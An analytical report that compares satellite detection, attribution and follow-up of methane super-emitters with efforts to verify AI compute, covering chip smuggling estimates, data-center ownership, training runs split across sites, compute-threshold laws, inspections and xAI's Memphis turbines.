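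Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and neither has been proven in court. One is Megaspeed. In the other, the US Department of Justice has charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Cases with firmer evidence involve far fewer chips. In the Hao Global plea deal, for example, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

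The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an even wider range than the first estimate.

Other estimates are similar but share some of the same assumptions. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's model of the grey market both build on the CNAS figure, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

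Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said there is no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, contradicted him, Quartz reports. The plea deal is also hard to reconcile with Huang's claim, and his argument about weight applies only to the largest systems, since a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg. Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025).

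### What customs records add

Customs records can offer evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China for the same trade. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A smuggler would have reason to falsify only the Malaysian records, because paperwork there could expose the diversion, while selling the chips is legal in China.

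But trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the US would need to import about 15 percent of the world's chip production to cover what it uses, while official records show 3 percent. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside phones and servers, which customs officers record under other headings.

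Epoch AI has nevertheless used customs and production data to estimate where AI computing power ends up. It puts 72 percent of the total since 2022 in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. The ownership data give China 5.5 percent, and adding the central smuggling estimate raises that to almost 9 percent. The two approaches cover different periods, so comparing them is only a rough check, but their similar results make a very large error in either one less likely.

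Searching for individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the amount in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it would miss shipments from smugglers careful enough to leave the name out.

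Governments could demand better records. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia planned tighter rules. Even a perfect record of arrivals wouldn't show whether the chips stayed. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases leaves out attempts known to have failed, but it includes a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

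### Asking a chip where it is

A location check could show whether a chip had moved since the last inspection. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can beat the speed of light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away and can't be in mainland China. Slow internet connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The main weakness is that someone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could send the reply from another place.

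US law does not yet seem to require location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, and in 2026 its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software to estimate a chip's location from its response times, initially for Blackwell chips. Customers would choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could decline.

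If the check were mandatory, Nvidia would at least know from missing replies which chips to ask about. Some would be broken or switched off, and the owner could show them to an inspector. The method could show which country a chip is in but not which building, and it would not cover Huawei's chips unless China agreed to a similar system.

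## Identifying who is responsible for a plume or a training run

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Methane analysts face a similar problem when they find a plume, because they need to know which company has to fix the equipment.

### From a plume to a company

Carbon Mapper (2025) defines attribution as linking a plume's origin to a facility or piece of infrastructure and, where there is enough information, to an owner or operator. Attribution usually takes four steps.

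1. The analyst traces the plume upwind to the point where it starts. The gas thins out as it drifts, so the plume's shape and the wind direction together point to the origin. The US super-emitter program requires a location accurate to within 50 metres.
2. The analyst compares that point with a sharper photograph and a map of wells, pipelines and plants, and picks the likeliest equipment. The photograph has to be recent enough to show what stood there on the day of the plume.
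3. The analyst looks up who operates the equipment.
4. At least one colleague checks the result.

A plume near Moscow shows how the first two steps work. On 18 June 2021, TROPOMI detected a large plume about 100 km northeast of the city. *Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3* (2022) describes how sharper images revealed two separate plumes, one from a small installation beside a pipeline and the other from Gazprom's Pereslavskoye compressor station. An analyst with only the TROPOMI image could have blamed a single site for all the gas.

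Analysts review all of the detections made by MARS's software before MARS notifies anyone, partly because the software wrongly flags many images that contain no plume. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes this software, which scans images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat. In a test on 43,529 images from 2024, it found 79 percent of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the images that had none. Only 1,813 of the images contained a plume. At those rates, the software would flag about 1,430 real plumes and 3,340 empty images, so about seven in ten flags would be false.

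People also have to identify the site's operator. According to Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, no complete and current database shows who owns the world's oil and gas sites, which often change hands. For landfills, *Spotlight on the Top 25 Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026), from UCLA's STOP Methane Project, explains how the project's researchers looked for a "potentially responsible operator". At Silivri, near Istanbul, the plume's coordinates matched a map on the website of İSTAÇ, a subsidiary of the city government. In İzmir, the maps showed a large waste site but no operator, so the researchers relied on news reports about residents' complaints and court cases, which named the municipality.

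The operator's reply is often the best test of an attribution. The blind test in the Arizona desert couldn't test attribution, because the teams already knew where the stack was. At Meseta Espinosa in Argentina, the operator confirmed a plume that MARS had reported and traced it to a faulty separator, where low temperatures had diverted gas into a storage tank. At a site in Libya, the gas came from tanks of used drilling mud. Images from a satellite with 20 m pixels can direct an operator to the right site, but they can't show what is wrong with a separator.

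### Crowded fields and old records

Distance from known facilities is a sensible guide to a methane plume's source when wells are far apart, but it is much less reliable when two companies work side by side. For one survey of the Permian Basin, the Environmental Defense Fund assigned each plume to the most likely operator by its distance from known wells, gas-handling sites and pipelines. Carbon Mapper's *The Near-Term Mitigation Opportunity of Super-Emitters* (2025) reports that, during a later 13-day aircraft survey of New Mexico's part of the basin, the team found more than 1,380 plumes and provisionally traced them to about 529 facilities.

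Global Energy Monitor's *Global Methane Emitters Tracker methodology* sets a stricter rule. Its analysts assign a plume to a well only if the plume starts within 10 m of the well and there is no other obvious source nearby, or if it starts inside a clearly defined well pad. Even then, the well's number identifies the whole pad, because the gas could be coming from a tank, a pipe or another well. Some plumes start between several pumps, and others start over bare ground, where the only possible source is a pipeline that may run underneath.

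Coarse pixels make it harder to identify who is responsible for a methane plume. One TROPOMI pixel covers about 38 square kilometres, which in an oil field can include many wells. UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions* explains that the system sends a notification only after a higher-resolution satellite has located the emissions at a particular facility. If a release ends before such a satellite passes over, the responsible operator may never be identified.

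An analyst can also identify the right equipment but name the wrong company. Global Energy Monitor warns that the operator listed in its database may not have been the operator when the plume appeared. Companies don't always confirm a match, either. The Chemical Engineer's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* describes a flare in Iraq that appears to have been in the Zubair field. Eni, the field's lead operator, did not confirm that it had closed that particular source.

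Methane plumes are hard to attribute mostly because information is missing, and someone with a gas detector and an up-to-date register could usually work out who is responsible. For AI, an inspector who has visited the site and knows its operator may still not know who is responsible for a training run.

### Who does what at Abilene

An AI data center can involve a landowner, a developer that constructs the buildings, an operator that runs them, an owner of the chips, and a tenant that rents the chips to train or run a model. One company may have several of these roles, as Google does when it puts its own chips in its own buildings, or the roles may be split among different companies, as they are at the Stargate site in Abilene.

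| Role | At Abilene | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | No entry in Epoch AI's database | County land records |
| Developer | Crusoe | Permits, tax agreements, company reports |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Company filings, purchase records |
| User of the chips | OpenAI | Cloud contract, company statements |
| Model | No entry in Epoch AI's database | The user's own training records |

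The entries for Oracle and OpenAI come from Epoch AI, which labels both "confident", the highest of its three levels. "Owner" in its database means the owner of the chips, who may neither own nor run the building. Crusoe's role is also public, and Epoch AI draws on the company's 2024 impact report for the site's power capacity and chip count.

Analysts didn't get any of these names from the shape of the buildings. They can sometimes recognize a company's standard design, as they did with Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. But the chillers at Abilene would look the same if Microsoft owned the chips and Anthropic rented them.

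Many sites are less well documented than Abilene. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it each one uses. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. Epoch AI lists a chip owner for 86 of its 96 data centers and a user for only 71, even counting entries it marks as speculative. These figures mostly describe large American sites, and a government trying to identify the users of a rival's data centers would probably do worse.

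A data center's user can also change without any visible sign. If Oracle reassigned two of Abilene's eight buildings to another AI company, the new customer's engineers could log in from anywhere, and the same chips would release their heat through the same fans. An oil well can also change operators without any visible sign, but the new operator takes over the existing leak. A new data center tenant could replace the previous tenant's training run with its own, so an attribution that was correct in March could be wrong in April.

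### One site with many runs, one run on many sites

A training run isn't tied to a particular site the way a methane plume is tied to the place where the gas escapes. This causes two problems that methane analysts don't have.

One site can host many training runs and many customers. Epoch AI puts Abilene at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and a training run that used 10²⁶ FLOP over a month would need only about a tenth of that capacity. The rest could be used to serve customers or train nine more models of that size. If OpenAI is the only user, an observer can at least attribute all of the computing to that company. At a site with several tenants, the observer would also need to know each tenant's share.

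The opposite problem is a single run that uses several sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s if trends continued. The two data centers with the most computing capacity on its current list, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have 2.13 million H100-equivalents between them. Both may grow, but a developer that can't get enough chips in one place has a reason to use several sites.

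The simplest method is to give each site a full copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on different data, and from time to time the sites exchange their changes and average them. If the chips wait during the exchange, the lost time is

Share of time lost = E / (K × B + E)

where E is the time an exchange takes, B the time to process one batch of data and K the number of batches between exchanges. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At two bytes each, they come to 200 gigabytes, which takes 4 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Suppose that a batch takes one second.

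| Link between sites | Time per exchange | Lost if sites exchange after every batch | Lost if they exchange every 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 4 seconds | 80% | 4% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 27 minutes | Over 99% | 94% |

Exchanging less often saves time, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same computation. Developers can also compress what they send or keep computing during the exchange, which would make these figures too pessimistic.

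Developers have already split training runs across data centers. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says the company trained the model on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center, but it doesn't give the total computation or how much splitting the run reduced efficiency. A much smaller run gives some idea of the loss. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. Its 2024 technical report says the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all of them were in the United States.

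Training INTELLECT-1 on 112 chips took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the most powerful models of 2024 needed, and the same method may not work for a million chips. But the run was six times the size at which the strictest draft treaty would start monitoring training. Each machine held eight chips, so no single machine would have reached the treaty's 16-chip threshold for monitoring a cluster.

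Splitting a run across sites weakens any limit that inspectors check one site at a time. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer splits a run across four sites that each do 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Power readings from any one site would be consistent with a permitted run, but the whole run would be 60 percent over the cap. To detect the violation, a verifier would have to add up each user's compute across sites, and Epoch AI's database lists no user for about a quarter of its sites.

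The connections between the sites may be a better place to look. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit connections between groups of chips could also help, because the slow link in the table would make a split run very inefficient. But a photograph doesn't show how much data a buried cable carries. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center if they share a chip owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them, so its boundaries don't show which buildings could work on the same run.

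Methane plumes can overlap, as they did near Moscow, but each source still releases its own gas, so repairing either one reduces the total. If a developer shut down one of the four sites, however, it could finish the same training run on the other three.

### Records that connect a site to its users

Analysts can fairly reliably link a large data center to its developer or operator, at least in countries with open records. The company behind it usually needs permission to build. According to Epoch AI, US permit applications often give the address, the number of planned buildings and the facility's owner. A tax agreement can also help, as one did for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. But some local governments don't publish their permits, and the rules vary widely between countries.

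A lease can connect the company that owns the building to the one that fills it with chips. Company filings may confirm the deal, but a company with many sites can report them all as one sum. The cloud contract is the most useful document for finding the tenant, because it should show who the customer is and how much capacity the customer has bought. Outsiders are least likely to see this document, so a verifier would probably need a legal right to demand it.

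Outside observers cannot reliably link a site to a particular model. Only the customer's own records connect the chips to a model, and a verifier would have to check those records through compute accounting.

How much of the chain of responsibility a verifier needs to trace depends on the agreement. If each government answered for all the computing on its territory, the verifier would only need to know which country each site is in, and Epoch AI has that for all 96 sites. Location would not be enough under an agreement that limited what each country's companies could train, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia or the United States, and the verifier would attribute its training to the host country.

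## Whether a detection makes anyone act

After a leak is traced to the right operator, someone still has to tell the operator, who then has to find the fault and repair it. UNEP has published figures on how often a repair follows an alert from MARS.

### What happens after a MARS alert

In 2026, the International Energy Agency published *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for countries that receive these alerts. The agency wrote it with UNEP's help, partly because so few alerts were getting a reply.

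An alert is an email with a short report attached. The report gives the plume's coordinates, the detection time, the estimated emission rate, the likely operator, the satellite used and images of the plume. UNEP usually sends the alert one to seven days after the satellite pass. It goes to a "focal point", an official or agency that the government has nominated to receive alerts. If there is none, UNEP writes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP and hopes the message reaches someone who can call the operator. Companies in UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, also get a copy. Thirty days later, UNEP publishes the detection and whether anyone has replied.

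UNEP cannot order a repair, so any repair depends on the government and the operator. The IEA proposes five steps, with deadlines based on the size of the leak and whether satellites have detected plumes at the same place before.

| Step | Most urgent alerts | Least urgent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Assign an official and rank the alert | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Notify the operator | 24 hours | 72 hours |
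| Operator finds the source, repairs it or plans the repair, and reports back | 10 days | 30 days |
| Official checks the operator's report | 10 days | 30 days |
| Record the event and reply to UNEP | 8 days | 24 days |
| Total | 30 days | 90 days |

Any leak above 5 tonnes an hour counts as most urgent. About a quarter of the events that MARS has observed are that large.

The operator's search for the source is routine. The IEA advises starting with maintenance logs and data from control devices, and visiting the site if those don't explain the plume. It also suggests that operators list their equipment in advance by how much gas each piece could release. If an alert is for a leak of 5 tonnes an hour, the crew can then skip everything too small to leak at that rate. An estimate accurate to a factor of two is good enough for this.

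Sometimes the crew finds nothing. The IEA warns officials not to conclude that the satellite was wrong, because the release may have ended. It says that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong".

### Answered alerts and repaired leaks

The figures for MARS are easy to misread because UNEP counts "answered" alerts and "mitigated" sources separately. An alert is answered when someone investigates and sends information back. The answer might be that the operator has fixed a valve, that the release was planned maintenance, or that a repair must wait for next year's budget. UNEP counts a source as mitigated only after confirming that someone acted to reduce the emissions.

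| Date of figures | Alerts sent | Alerts answered | Sources mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | 1% (15 alerts) | A handful |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 in 10 countries |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | 41 in 11 countries |
| November 2026 | No new total | No new total | 46 in 13 countries |

The 2024 figures come from UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024), and the October 2025 figures come from UNEP's annual report, as summarized in Oil Review Middle East's *More action on methane emissions needed*. The 12 percent was a big improvement on the year before, but UN News (2025) overstated it as the share of alerts "leading to action". For June 2026, UNEP (2026) reports the 13 percent figure and says it had verified over 40 mitigations in ten countries, while The Chemical Engineer reports 41 in eleven. The newest figures come from a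 UNEP announcement that Business News This Week reprinted as *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026).

One leaking well can set off many alerts, and some plumes come from short releases that need no repair, so dividing 46 by 5,000 does not give the share of leaks that operators repair. The difference between answering an alert and repairing a leak is clearer in Turkmenistan. National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism* reports that MARS sent Turkmenistan 192 alerts in a year and that the country answered about 20 percent, or roughly 38. The country has stopped eight leaks since November 2024.

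Operators have stopped few sources, but those were large. According to The Chemical Engineer, the first 41 had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, or some 350,000 tonnes a year. The IEA reports that satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024. By this rough comparison, stopping the 41 sources cut annual emissions by an amount equal to about 7 percent of that total.

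UNEP's own measure of success is less convincing, because it seems to count gas that had already escaped. In November 2026, UNEP announced "total cuts" in methane equivalent to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. It also equated the 125,000 tonnes from the five newest cases with nearly 2.5 million cars. At that rate, 26 million cars correspond to about 1.3 million tonnes, almost exactly what the 46 sources had released before they stopped. The real saving is whatever the sources would have emitted afterwards, which nobody can observe.

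### What governments need in order to respond

Response rates vary widely between countries. By June 2026, ten countries had reached at least 80 percent. UNEP counted 13 in November, nine of them at 100 percent. It also named four countries that had joined the group since June, which would make 14, so one of the original ten may have fallen below 80 percent.

The IEA attributes much of the variation in response rates to whether a country has nominated a focal point. Nearly a third of emission sources get a response in countries that have, compared with 2 percent in the 14 countries that have received alerts without nominating anyone. Nine of those 14 have never replied. Some of this is surely selection, because a government that nominates someone was probably more willing to reply anyway, but emailing a diplomat with no connection to the gas industry is also a poor way to reach an engineer.

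Besides naming a focal point, the IEA wants governments to give it or another authority clear legal power to make operators respond, hand over information and reduce emissions. It also recommends an up-to-date register of facilities with a contact for each, and enough staff to follow up. Many governments have nominated someone inside the national oil company. This is convenient when the company runs the leaking site, but it means the company receives complaints about its own emissions.

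### Why an operator might want to know

In most of the documented repairs, it helped that the operator had no use for the leak. In Alberta, a ball valve had failed on equipment used to send cleaning devices through a pipeline. The Chemical Engineer's *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions* reports that workers finished the repair a week after a satellite first detected the plume. A crew in Kazakhstan found its leaking valve by sight, sound and smell, and with soap foam, which bubbles where gas escapes. In Nigeria, a leak had gone on for six months, and the operator then stopped it in under two weeks by replacing faulty equipment.

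These are some of the easiest cases. Repairs often take one to eight months and sometimes more than a year, so many would miss the IEA's deadlines.

The escaping gas is also worth money. US traders price gas per million British thermal units of energy, and a tonne of methane contains about 53 million. At an illustrative price of $3 per million, a tonne is worth about $160. A leak of 2.7 tonnes an hour would lose about $10,000 worth of gas a day, so a new valve could pay for itself quickly.

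The European Commission's *Methane emissions* estimates that 30 percent of the possible reductions in flaring, venting and leaking would have no net cost. The other 70 percent would cost the operator something, though in most cases very little. Gas is worth nothing to an operator without a pipeline to carry it away, and some releases are harder to stop than a leaking valve. For example, two of the sources mitigated in 2026 were vents at gas wells where water in the gas kept putting out the flare.

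Saving gas does not seem to be enough reason for the industry to stop leaks without rules. KJZZ's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026) quotes Jon Goldstein of the Environmental Defense Fund, who argues that gas sales offset much of the cost of stopping leaks. But it also reports that the oil and gas industry vigorously opposed the 2023 US rules. An operator may welcome news of a broken valve but still not want a legal duty to look for one whenever an outside party reports a plume detected by satellite.

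### Duties to investigate someone else's detection

On paper, the United States requires operators to act on some methane detections. Under the *Methane Super Emitter Program*, a certified third party can report a release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The operator must start investigating within five days of hearing from the EPA, report its findings within 15 days and repair any leak that certain EPA standards cover. If the operator doesn't report in time, the EPA intends to publish the name of the company it reasonably believes is responsible.

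The EPA has delayed the program until 22 January 2027 and may abolish it before then. According to The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026), the agency proposed on 29 October 2026 to rescind the program, with comments due by 16 December. It cites a lack of evidence about the nature and duration of super-emitter events, and questions whether the law authorizes a program based on third-party reports. The concern about duration is reasonable because a satellite captures only a moment, but an investigation is meant to establish what happened before and after it.

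The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024) relies more on diplomacy. EUR-Lex's *Reducing methane emissions in the energy sector*, an official summary, describes both a monitoring tool that uses satellite data and a "rapid reaction mechanism" that notifies EU members and other countries of super-emitting events. The EU's strongest leverage over foreign producers is access to its market, but applying that leverage will take longer than planned. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports a provisional deal on 19 November to delay importers' monitoring and reporting duties from 2027 to 2029.

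### What an alert about AI compute would say

Suppose that an international body sent similar alerts about AI data centers. The analyst's methods could fill in much of the form.

| Part of the alert | Methane plume | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Where | A facility, often a piece of equipment | A building |
| How much | Tonnes an hour, to perhaps a factor of two | IT power, usually within a factor of 1.4 at sites where the method works; computing capacity less certain |
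| Who | The likely operator | Often the developer or operator, less often the user of the chips |
| What is wrong | Methane is escaping | Nothing that an image can show |
| What to do | Find the source and stop it | Depends on a rule that someone would have to write |

A methane alert gives people a reason to act because nearly everyone agrees that a large, unplanned release is bad. A photograph of a data center with 100 MW of cooling, by contrast, shows a business doing what it told its investors it would do, and the cooling equipment doesn't reveal whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model.

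Detecting a data center may also tell nobody who can act on it anything new. The operator of a leaking well may not know about the leak, so a methane alert is useful to the one party that can fix it. A data center's operator already knows about the facility, and the host government usually does too, since it may have approved the building and promised it a tax break. The alert would be news mainly to rival governments, journalists and researchers, who can't shut the facility down.

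Responding to an alert can also save a gas company money, but it would cost an AI company money if it meant shutting down a building. At $37,500 each, the 50,000 chips in one Abilene building would cost about $1.9 billion. If they last five years, each idle day wastes about $1 million. That is a hundred times the $10,000 of gas a day that a gas company might recover, not counting lost customers.

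Host governments may also be reluctant to act on a detection. Donald Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve US leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state that regards its data centers as a strategic asset is likely to see a foreign alert about them as a sign of success or as spying, rather than as a reason to act.

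An alert can still lead to action when a data center breaks an ordinary law. The litigation over xAI's gas turbines, for instance, concerns air pollution, where permits can be compared with what is on the ground. An alert about computing would need a similar legal duty, one that depends on the amount of compute.

### Laws that an amount of compute can trigger

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a way to act on a detection. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model has passed the threshold without notification or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission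 can then demand documents and evaluate the model. It has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

In principle, the panel could use satellite images, because the Act lets it include information it has gathered itself. But it has to give reasons for suspecting a particular model and name a contact at the company that developed it, and an image of a building doesn't identify the model or the company.

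The threshold is also so low that an estimate of capacity reveals little. Since 100 MW of Blackwell chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 hours, every large AI site could pass the threshold in a day or two, including sites that only serve customers. A 1 MW site, which satellites would probably miss, could pass it in about four months. Images could at most support a case based on other evidence, for example if a former employee reported a large training run and the company replied that it had no suitable data center.

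The Act also imposes these duties only on developers that put their models on the EU market, wherever they train them. A foreign government that trained a model in secret for its own use would not have to notify the Commission.

An abandoned American rule would have suited satellite monitoring much better. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to require these reports regularly. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the government withdrew the proposed rule in 2025.

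This rule applied to a cluster's capacity, whether or not anyone had used it for training, and analysts estimate capacity from cooling equipment. Its threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second is about 50,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that one building in Abilene has 127,000, so the building would exceed the threshold even if the estimate were twice the true figure. An official who saw a building like that in a satellite image and found no report from its owner would have had a specific question to ask. Unlike the Super Emitter Program, the rule gave outsiders no formal role, but officials could easily have checked a tip with a photograph against the reports.

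State law offers less basis for acting on a detection. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers new electricity users that need 75 MW or more. It requires a developer to tell the utility about its backup generators and about any duplicate request for power elsewhere in the state. These rules are meant to protect the grid, so they apply equally to an AI data center and a steelworks. The developer's request for a connection triggers them, whether or not an outsider has photographed the site.

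### When an image can lead to an inspection

Nuclear monitoring provides the strongest argument that satellite images can matter without showing a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can follow up an image with a visit, so the image only has to give the agency good reason to check.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is a case where detection led to action. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and a research institute in Washington published commercial satellite images of it that December. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The images had made it hard to deny that there was a site to inspect, though they could not have shown what was in the halls, much of which was underground.

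Inspectors of AI data centers could use images in the same way. An agreement would also fix the main defect of a compute alert, which is that the analyst has to show what the chips were doing. If states had to declare every data center above 10 MW, an undeclared one would itself be a violation. If images showed that a declared data center had gained 20 chillers between two visits, inspectors could ask what the chillers were for.

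For a satellite detection to lead to an inspection, inspectors would need the right to quickly visit places that the host had not declared. The IAEA has had this problem because its standard agreements concentrate routine inspections on declared nuclear material. In the 1990s it developed the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access, typically at 24 hours' notice. The protocol binds only the states that have accepted it.

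The inspectors would also need to find something when they arrived. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, but computing leaves no such residue. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of 130 kg each, which is about 160 tonnes, or eight 20-tonne truckloads. Removing them overnight would be difficult, but a few weeks of negotiation over access would give the operator plenty of time. The inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious of an empty hall that still had 10 MW of chillers. If the servers stayed, the inspectors could count the chips but would need trustworthy records to learn what the chips had computed.

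False alarms would be a bigger problem in monitoring AI compute than in monitoring methane. An unnecessary email from MARS does little harm, but a state will not tolerate many fruitless searches of its hospitals and military sites.

Finally, somebody has to respond if the state refuses an inspection. In February 1993, the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. Samples from earlier inspections had already cast doubt on the country's account of its plutonium. The board asked North Korea to admit inspectors, but it refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors still didn't get in, even though the images were good enough to justify an inspection and the treaty was in force.

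This is the best proposed use of imagery for monitoring AI compute, and it is realistic for large sites. But it depends almost entirely on the agreement, because without a duty to declare data centers and a right to visit them, an image shows only a building.

### Where the US and China stand

The two countries with the most AI compute have started to talk but have not announced anything of this kind. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the next session by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments also promise a channel for communicating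 about AI incidents. Neither quoted statement mentions limits on training, declarations of data centers or inspections.

The Straits Times reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, but added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences.

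Like MARS, the incident channel lets one party warn another. But a government would mostly use it to report trouble it already knew about, such as an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The United States could also use it to ask about a large unexplained building in Inner Mongolia, and China could ask about one in Texas, but neither government has said it would have to answer.

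## The gas turbines at xAI's data centers

The nearest thing to a full test of this chain, from detection to response, comes from xAI's data centers around Memphis. xAI had brought in gas turbines there to get power quickly. Outsiders photographed the turbines, showed that they were running, named xAI as the company responsible, and sued it under air pollution law.

Much of the published evidence comes from the side suing xAI. The plaintiff is the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and two environmental law groups represent it, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and Earthjustice. No court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, so recent reports also call it SpaceXAI.

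### Thirty-five turbines at Colossus 1

Residents noticed rows of turbines at xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, in the summer of 2024. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the group asked the Shelby County Health Department on 1 August for any permits covering them, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) obtained photographs taken from a plane that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. An idle turbine looks much like a working one in an ordinary photograph, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. The thermal images, dated 24 April, showed more than 30 turbines running. It is easier to tell whether a turbine is running than whether a chiller is, because a turbine's exhaust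 is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air.

BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that a flight on 15 June showed 26 turbines at the site, despite claims that half the turbines were being removed. Three of the 26 were new, and the total power output was almost unchanged. Two days later SELC sent xAI a formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue. xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines, and in July the health department approved a permit for the other 15.

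SELC credits its notice for the removal. The notice may well have sped it up, but if there were 35 turbines in April and 26 in June, including three new ones, at least 12 of the April turbines were gone before xAI received the notice.

SELC's timeline also mentions a study, reported in TIME, that used NASA satellite data and found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide in the air after xAI arrived. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, but cars and other power plants do too, so a 3 percent rise would have been weak evidence against any particular site and much easier to dispute than the photographs.

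### From 3 turbines to 69 at Southaven

In July 2025, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from xAI's second data center, Colossus 2. xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to generate power there with gas turbines. Four days later, the department replied that the turbines needed no air permit. It considered them "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months.

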